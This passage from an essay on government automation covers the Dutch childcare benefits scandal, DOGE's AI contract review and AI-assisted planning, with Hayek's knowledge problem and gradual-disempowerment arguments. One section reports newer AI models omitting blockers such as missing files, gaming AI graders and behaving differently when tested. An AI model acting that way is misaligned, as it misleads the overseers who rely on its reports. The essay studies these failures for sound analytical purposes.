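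Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents must pay the other €2,000. If they have proof of paying only €1,500, a proportional rule would take back about €420, but the tax authority would take back the whole €10,000.

Officials could say in their defense that the country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Politicians had also demanded tougher checks after a benefit fraud involving Bulgarian migrants came to light in 2013.

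The risk model scored each application, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that, from March 2016 to October 2018, the score had depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Extra checks can cause unequal harm even if staff treat everyone they check alike. In a hypothetical case, two groups each have 1,000 families, and 10 percent of the families in each group have made a small mistake. If staff check 100 families in the first group and 300 in the second, they will find about 10 mistakes in the first and 30 in the second. Under the all-or-nothing rule, three times as many families will lose a year's benefit in the second group as in the first. If officials then compare the totals without allowing for the number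 of checks, they will also conclude that the second group is less honest.

Some of the worst treatment did not involve the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to more than 200 families because it suspected the Eindhoven childminding agency they used. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her warning came after much of the harm had already happened. In August 2017 the national ombudsman also recommended compensation. Palmen's superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

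*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, criticized ministers and the tax authority. It also criticized parliament for writing a law with little room for individual circumstances, and the courts for upholding the harshest reading of it. The government resigned in January 2021, though the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later.

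Victims can receive at least €30,000, and more if they show larger losses. By early 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognized about 40,000 as victims, but many were still waiting for officials to assess their full losses. By then Palmen had joined the government as the junior minister responsible for compensation.

### Generative AI in government offices

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, used generative AI to look for contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis of it in June 2025.

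Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with no background in health care, wrote a program that gave a general-purpose language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars.

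The model was instructed to judge whether the department's own employees could do the work. That depends on which employees a hospital has and what they already do, which can't be determined from the opening pages of a contract. The flagged contracts included one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. ProPublica found that the department had ended at least two dozen contracts on the list, but ProPublica could not always tell whether the AI's judgment was the reason.

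Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. The department defended the review and said its staff examined contracts before canceling them. Such a check is a better safeguard than Robodebt had, if the staff have the time and authority to disagree with the list.

British trials have produced more encouraging results. In the last three months of 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for drafting, summarizing and searching documents. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are not very good at estimating such savings, and a smaller evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no strong evidence that the department had become more productive. In its tests, people using the assistant wrote emails and summaries faster and better, but analyzed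 spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

A narrower British tool, called Consult, sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes. In 2025 it processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Reading that many responses by hand would have taken months. Errors were also easy to correct because the experts still had the original responses, and nobody lost money if the tool put a response under the wrong theme.

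### How the schemes ended

Most of the direct harm in these cases was financial, so officials could later refund much of it, though they could not undo the suicides or the years families spent in debt. No government took a country's food or moved millions of people from their homes. The cases are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government used AI to run an economy.

These cases are better evidence about safeguards. Lawsuits ended Robodebt, and reporters, members of parliament and a public inquiry forced the Dutch government to admit what it had done. China's peasants had none of these safeguards in 1959. But the safeguards worked slowly in both Australia and the Netherlands. Australia stopped relying on averaging five years after the first legal advice against it, and 32 months after Carney's ruling. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court contributed to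 the harm for years.

More capable software would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt. After Amato sued, officials got her payslips from her employers and worked out the correct figure. They could have done this all along, but checking with employers took staff time, and the scheme was supposed to save money by avoiding that work.

The cases also share the selection problem Geddes described. They are well known because they failed in countries where people could sue the government and see its documents. Nobody has a full count of the automated systems that work well, so these failures can't show how often automation goes wrong. Similar schemes may also exist in countries where tribunals are weak and reporters can be jailed, but outsiders would be much less likely to hear about them.

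## Plans to govern with AI, and whether computation removes the old limits

Robodebt used arithmetic that anyone could do by hand. Plans to govern with AI would give AI systems a larger role in government, which could include administering services, drafting or choosing policy, planning an economy, or designing lasting institutions. An office can replace software that handles applications badly, but a constitution that an AI system wrote and enforces may be permanent.

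Albania has the best-known plan to have AI administer part of a government. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister. He said it would take over decisions on public tenders and promised that the tenders would become completely free of corruption. Diella had begun earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for the system.

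The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to help write its laws. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office to build a system that would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public service data, track the laws' effects and suggest changes. The government expected lawmaking to become up to 70 percent faster, with people still deciding what to enact.

In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine an AI system that adjusts tax policy by itself, using feedback from experiments, to reduce economic inequality. They think such a system is possible but would push aside other political values. A voter may want less inequality and also believe that people should keep most of what they earn, but the system would pursue only the aim officials gave it.

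AI that plans a whole economy is still mostly an idea in books and speeches, and the real experiments are tiny. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) mentions one in which the AI company Anthropic let a model make every key decision for a small shop, which failed to make a profit. AI models have improved greatly since then, so this is weak evidence about what current ones could do.

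Plans for AI to establish lasting institutions exist only in theory. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. They did not recommend building such institutions, which could protect a terrible constitution as well as a good one.

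### The knowledge problem, premise by premise

The classic objection to central planning is the knowledge problem, the claim that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among many people and cannot all reach a planner. It grew out of a slightly different argument that Ludwig von Mises made in 1920. A planner building a power station can use more steel and less concrete, or the reverse. To choose well, she has to know what else the steel and concrete could have produced, and a market price summarizes this in one number. Mises argued that such prices arise only when owners trade, so a state that owns all the factories has no genuine prices for machines and materials.

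The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that the state could set prices itself. A planning board would announce prices for goods such as steel, and managers would keep their costs as low as they could at those prices. The board would raise the price of steel if managers ordered more than the mills produced, and lower it if steel piled up. After enough rounds, supply would match demand. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange added that a computer could solve the whole problem in less than a second.

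Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" challenged the assumption that the board could ever have the right data. His argument has five premises:

1. Using resources well depends on knowing particular circumstances, such as which truck is half empty today.
2. This knowledge is scattered among many people.
3. They can't pass much of it on, because it consists of practical skill or goes out of date before a report arrives.
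4. No single mind could process all of it anyway.
5. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it.

He concluded that decisions should stay with the person on the spot.

AI weakens the fourth premise most, since computers can already process far more information than any planning board. It also weakens the third. Sales records, cameras and transcripts now capture much of what only a shopkeeper used to know, and AI can find patterns in them that the shopkeeper never noticed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's data center may hold more information about surplus stock and half-filled trucks than a local manager has. The first two premises still hold, but scattered knowledge is less of an obstacle if a machine can gather it.

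### The case for centralization

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig develop this into a model of a firm with a head office and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Whether the head office or the local manager owns a café, the owner has more bargaining power when the two divide the profits, and so has more reason to put effort into it.

The answer to who should own the cafés depends mainly on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the head office coordinates the cafés. The second, α, is the share of the uncoordinated value of that effort that the manager could get without the head office. With two managers, and leaving out a term that is the same either way, a manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 if the head office owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. The head office always has at least as much incentive when it is the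 owner. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

For example, if managers could get half the value on their own, coordination would have to make their effort more than 2.5 times as valuable.

If managers can't pass on what they know, the result reverses. Each café is then useless to the head office without its manager, so owning several gives the office no extra bargaining power, and the managers should own them. This is Hayek's conclusion. But if AI can record and transfer the managers' knowledge, the head office should own the cafés.

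The head office may also be able to process information from only some of its cafés. With N cafés and the capacity to handle K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés where α is 0.2 and the head office can handle 10 of them, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets the head office handle all 100, about 1.2 times is enough.

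Some businesses moved this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, call in staff and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' market share has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig link such trends to information technology but accept that the trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

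The economist Avi Goldfarb replied that AI could equally favor small firms. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that a café chain's head office has practical knowledge too, about marketing and supply. If AI gives café managers that knowledge, they may no longer need a head office. By late 2024, 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, so the tools were not confined to large organizations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move away from the center, but expect centralization to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another.

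Goldfarb is also wary of drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of a firm, with good reason. Walmart can plan its deliveries because markets outside the company set the prices of trucks, fuel and labor. A planner of the whole economy would have no outside prices to use, which was Mises's original point. Walmart's customers can also shop elsewhere if it plans badly.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

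Hayek's followers also reply that some knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. Nobody knows how many customers will walk past two cafés to reach a new one until someone opens it. AI may use past sales to predict the number better than the owner can, but the owner finds out by risking her own money, and closes if she is wrong. A planner who relied only on predictions would never learn which rejected ideas would have worked.

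Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that AI systems do worst on rare cases and unusual tastes, though they expect this weakness to shrink. They add that if companies and consumers use AI too, they will create new possibilities that a planner's system has to take into account, so even with more computing power, the problem may grow as fast as the planner's ability to solve it.

People also change what they report once someone uses the reports to make decisions. Suppose a factory can produce 100 machines a year, and a planner sets each year's quota 5 percent above the previous year's output. If the manager makes 100, his next quota is 105, which he can't meet. If he makes 90, his next quota is 94.5, which he can easily meet. The planner's data then show a factory that makes 90 machines. Better measurement makes capacity harder to hide, but it doesn't give managers a reason to reveal it. If sensors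 could detect idle equipment, the manager could run the equipment slowly instead.

AI might even reduce the supply of knowledge. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people who learn about their own situation also add a little to what everyone knows. A farmer who works out why her beans failed, for example, also teaches her neighbors something about beans. If each farmer gets her planting decisions from an AI system, she has less reason to find out for herself, and the shared knowledge stops growing. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), which summarizes the research, warns that useful general knowledge could gradually disappear. This is a theoretical result, and it assumes that AI can't make discoveries that replace the lost learning.

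### False reports, old and new

In 1959 China's leaders depended on local officials for harvest figures. Software can now estimate crops from satellite images, which would make it very hard to sustain a claim that the national harvest had doubled in a year. AI could therefore prevent some false reporting of the kind that contributed to the Great Leap famine.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI can reinforce rulers' errors. Machine learning improves through feedback, but its own decisions can distort that feedback. If a system sends more police to one district, they will probably make more arrests there, which seems to confirm that the district needed them. Democracies make such mistakes too, but voters, courts and newspapers can bring in complaints from outside the system. An autocrat has silenced many of these critics, so his system learns from what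 citizens dare to say and what officials choose to record, then returns his beliefs to him as if they were independent evidence. An AI system that had learned from China's inflated official figures in 1958 would have reported a harvest of 375 million tons of grain.

The argument is strongest for subjects that only people can report, such as whether they resent a policy, and weaker for harvests, which an autocrat can measure without asking anyone. But accurate figures may not be enough, since Soviet leaders secretly had better harvest figures than the public and kept taking grain.

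*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a related explanation of why dictators hear so little bad news. Repression makes a dictator safer today but gives him more to lose if he falls from power. He therefore values loyalty in his advisers more than competence, and makes more mistakes. Even an AI adviser that was both competent and loyal might not solve this, because people would still choose its data and instructions, and they would have the usual reasons to please him.

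AI systems can also leave out bad news themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most tests of whether they behave as intended, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section called "Blocker Deception".

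Training can reward a model for work that looks complete, so it may fail to report a missing file even though it faces no threat of a labor camp. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees this danger in the same model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He calls Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Officials in Chinese counties with impossible yield targets similarly learned what their superiors rewarded.

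Software has the advantage that OpenAI could reduce the omissions with a few instructions, whereas Beijing could not have made village officials feel safe by instructing them. But a developer can correct only the omissions it finds. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees. When a court uses a simple statistical tool to estimate whether offenders will commit new crimes, the company that made it can publish the formula for experts to check. That remedy fails for a model that recognizes when it is being tested and behaves differently. Rost compared six existing ways of governing AI and found more strain where the systems were more capable. Some of the more capable systems also had the weakest rules, so the comparison can't show whether capability or weak rules caused the strain.

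### People who can refuse

Past programs depended on huge numbers of people, some of whom refused to go along. The officers of the Qing's New Army mutinied, and peasants and sailors forced Lenin to stop requisitioning grain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear that AI could remove this limit without any sudden seizure of power. Their argument about states has four main steps:

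1. States need citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police.
2. This need gives even harsh rulers a reason to keep citizens reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.
3. AI could do much of this work and produce much of the income that states tax.
4. States would then have less reason to heed their citizens, even if elections continued.

They compare such a state with governments that live on oil revenue and can ignore people who pay little tax. Soldiers and police also protect the public, because they come from the population and can disobey an order, whereas automated forces would disobey only if designed to.

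The Soviet and Chinese famines count against the second step. Both governments depended on peasants for food, labor and exports, which is one reason they took so much grain. A state that needs people may exploit them, so its dependence protects them only if they can withhold what it needs. Families in Tanzania could do this until 1973 by staying where they were.

The fourth step is also uncertain. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in democracies listen closely to them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. So strong institutions may protect people whom the state does not need economically. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those institutions developed while states needed most of their citizens, and that nobody knows how long they would last if that changed. We can't settle this from history, because no large state has ever been able to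 do without most of its people.

Officials can abuse the power to refuse. Mökander and Schroeder describe an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automation can increase freedom, because a clerk with no discretion can't demand a bribe or favor a cousin. This is a good reason to automate a clear and fair rule, but if the rule is bad, the clerk's discretion may be the only thing that softens it.

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) would require a human to be answerable for some decisions however capable AI becomes, because someone has to justify the decision and face the consequences. They leave open whether machines can match human judgment. They also doubt that the formal presence of a human is enough. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports that doubt, since the ministers answerable for it approved it on the basis of a false summary.

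### Faster plans and slow results

AI can speed up writing a policy much more than it can speed up the results. Suppose a government takes 10 months to draft a farming law and 24 months to try it in a few districts. If AI cuts the drafting time by 70 percent, the government saves 7 months out of 34, about a fifth of the total. To go much faster, it would have to shorten the trial or skip it.

Mökander and Schroeder note that AI systems could also run large policy experiments in real time. Such experiments would help measure effects that appear quickly, such as whether a clearer letter persuades more people to pay their taxes. They would help less with soil, schooling or political loyalty, where effects take longer to appear. Germany's foresters, for example, discovered their mistake only with the second crop of trees.

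A government that can draft laws quickly may also introduce many at once, which would worsen the problem Popper described of telling which reform caused which result. AI might help separate the effects if districts adopt the reforms at different times, but much less if the whole country adopts them together.

Rivalry is likely to make governments hurry. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on human officials to fear falling behind states that rely on AI. The Qing reformers after 1901 and Stalin in 1931 also believed they had little time. Some were right about the foreign threat, but being right did not make their programs safer at home.

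### Dissent inside AI developers

If governments come to depend on AI, the people best placed to notice a flaw may work for the company that built it. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of whether such people can speak freely. The company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

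The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

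These accounts don't strictly establish that anyone missed a warning. The company may have had a legitimate reason to enforce its rules, since a developer must keep some secrets to protect its users or its models. But colleagues who can't tell which account is true may still become more cautious, and a slight increase in one person's caution can silence a whole group.

AI researchers are much freer than Chinese officials were in 1959. They can find other jobs, hire lawyers and talk to reporters, as these three did. But they may have less access to the evidence after they leave.

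### The optimistic case

The strongest case for governing with AI is that it could supply what past reformers lacked, such as a way to test plans before carrying them out. Before the sparrow campaign, a simulation could have combined what biologists knew about the birds' diet with records of insects and harvests. Biologists disagreed about how much killing the birds would affect harvests, so a simulation that reflected this disagreement would have produced a wide range of results, some disastrous. That would have been a good reason to try the campaign in one county first.

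AI could also make it cheap to watch for harm. For example, a system might monitor 2,000 counties for hunger when 20 are starving. If it detected 90 percent of the starving counties and raised a false alarm in 5 percent of the others, it would produce 18 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 15 percent of the alarms would be real. But officials could visit all 117 counties in days and send food to the ones that need it.

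*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes the same trade-off in political surveillance, where a more sensitive system misses fewer real threats but leads to more innocent people being punished. A relief agency can use a sensitive system because a false alarm about hunger leads only to an unnecessary visit.

Peng Dehuai lost his post for one private letter, a risk an AI adviser does not face. A leader could routinely ask an AI system for the best objections to every plan, so no one would have to volunteer them. He could also do this in private, without losing authority by admitting doubt. If he shared the objections, human advisers who agreed might find it easier to say so.

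AI could also benefit people outside the leader's office. Mökander and Schroeder argue that a government has to state its goals precisely before AI can optimize a policy, which gives the public something definite to debate. Tanzania's government, for example, would have had to define "self-reliance." AI could also help poor countries provide services they don't have enough trained staff to run. Citizens could use it to find a mistake in an official's calculation and write an appeal.

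These benefits are plausible, and together they could help prevent many errors made from ignorance, but they do less to prevent errors made knowingly. A simulation can reflect its builders' assumptions, especially if they want a particular answer. Companies may train an AI adviser to please the customer, and a leader can replace one that annoys him. A monitoring system that finds hungry villages can also show grain collectors which villages still have food, and Stalin's government might have used one in 1932 to take more grain.

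### Where the analogy breaks

In *Understanding AI from Historical Lessons* (2018), the economist Chenggang Xu traces planned economies to intellectuals who saw the first industrial revolutions and concluded that people could now understand and control all of society. A third of the world's population lived in these economies at their height. Xu fears that governments and monopolies will overestimate big data and AI in the same way and try to replace markets with them.

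The comparison fits Lange's confidence in the computer well, but it fits the Great Leap less well because fixed quotas and false figures contributed more to the famine than faith in any machine did. Xu also claims that the harm from industrial revolutions, including climate change, always comes from overestimating technology. That claim is too broad, since most people who burned coal and oil were heating homes and running factories with technology that did what they expected.

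Xu's warning also depends on AI being less capable than its supporters believe. Soviet planners had paper forms and mechanical calculators, so their failure is weak evidence of what a far more capable system could do. If AI works as promised, the danger is closer to the one in Mökander and Schroeder's thought experiment, in which a system achieves its goal so well that other values are sacrificed.

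Stalin's death in 1953 and Mao's in 1976 allowed their successors to change course, and Deng Xiaoping's reforms began within about two years of Mao's death. Unlike these leaders, an AI system has no natural lifespan. It might also pursue aims that nobody intended, and the history of human planners offers no close precedent for that.

The older mistakes also mostly stayed within one country. Tanzania's badly placed villages did not damage Kenya's farms. If many governments rely on the same few AI models for advice, one flaw could mislead all of them at once, and each would have fewer neighbors with different policies to learn from.
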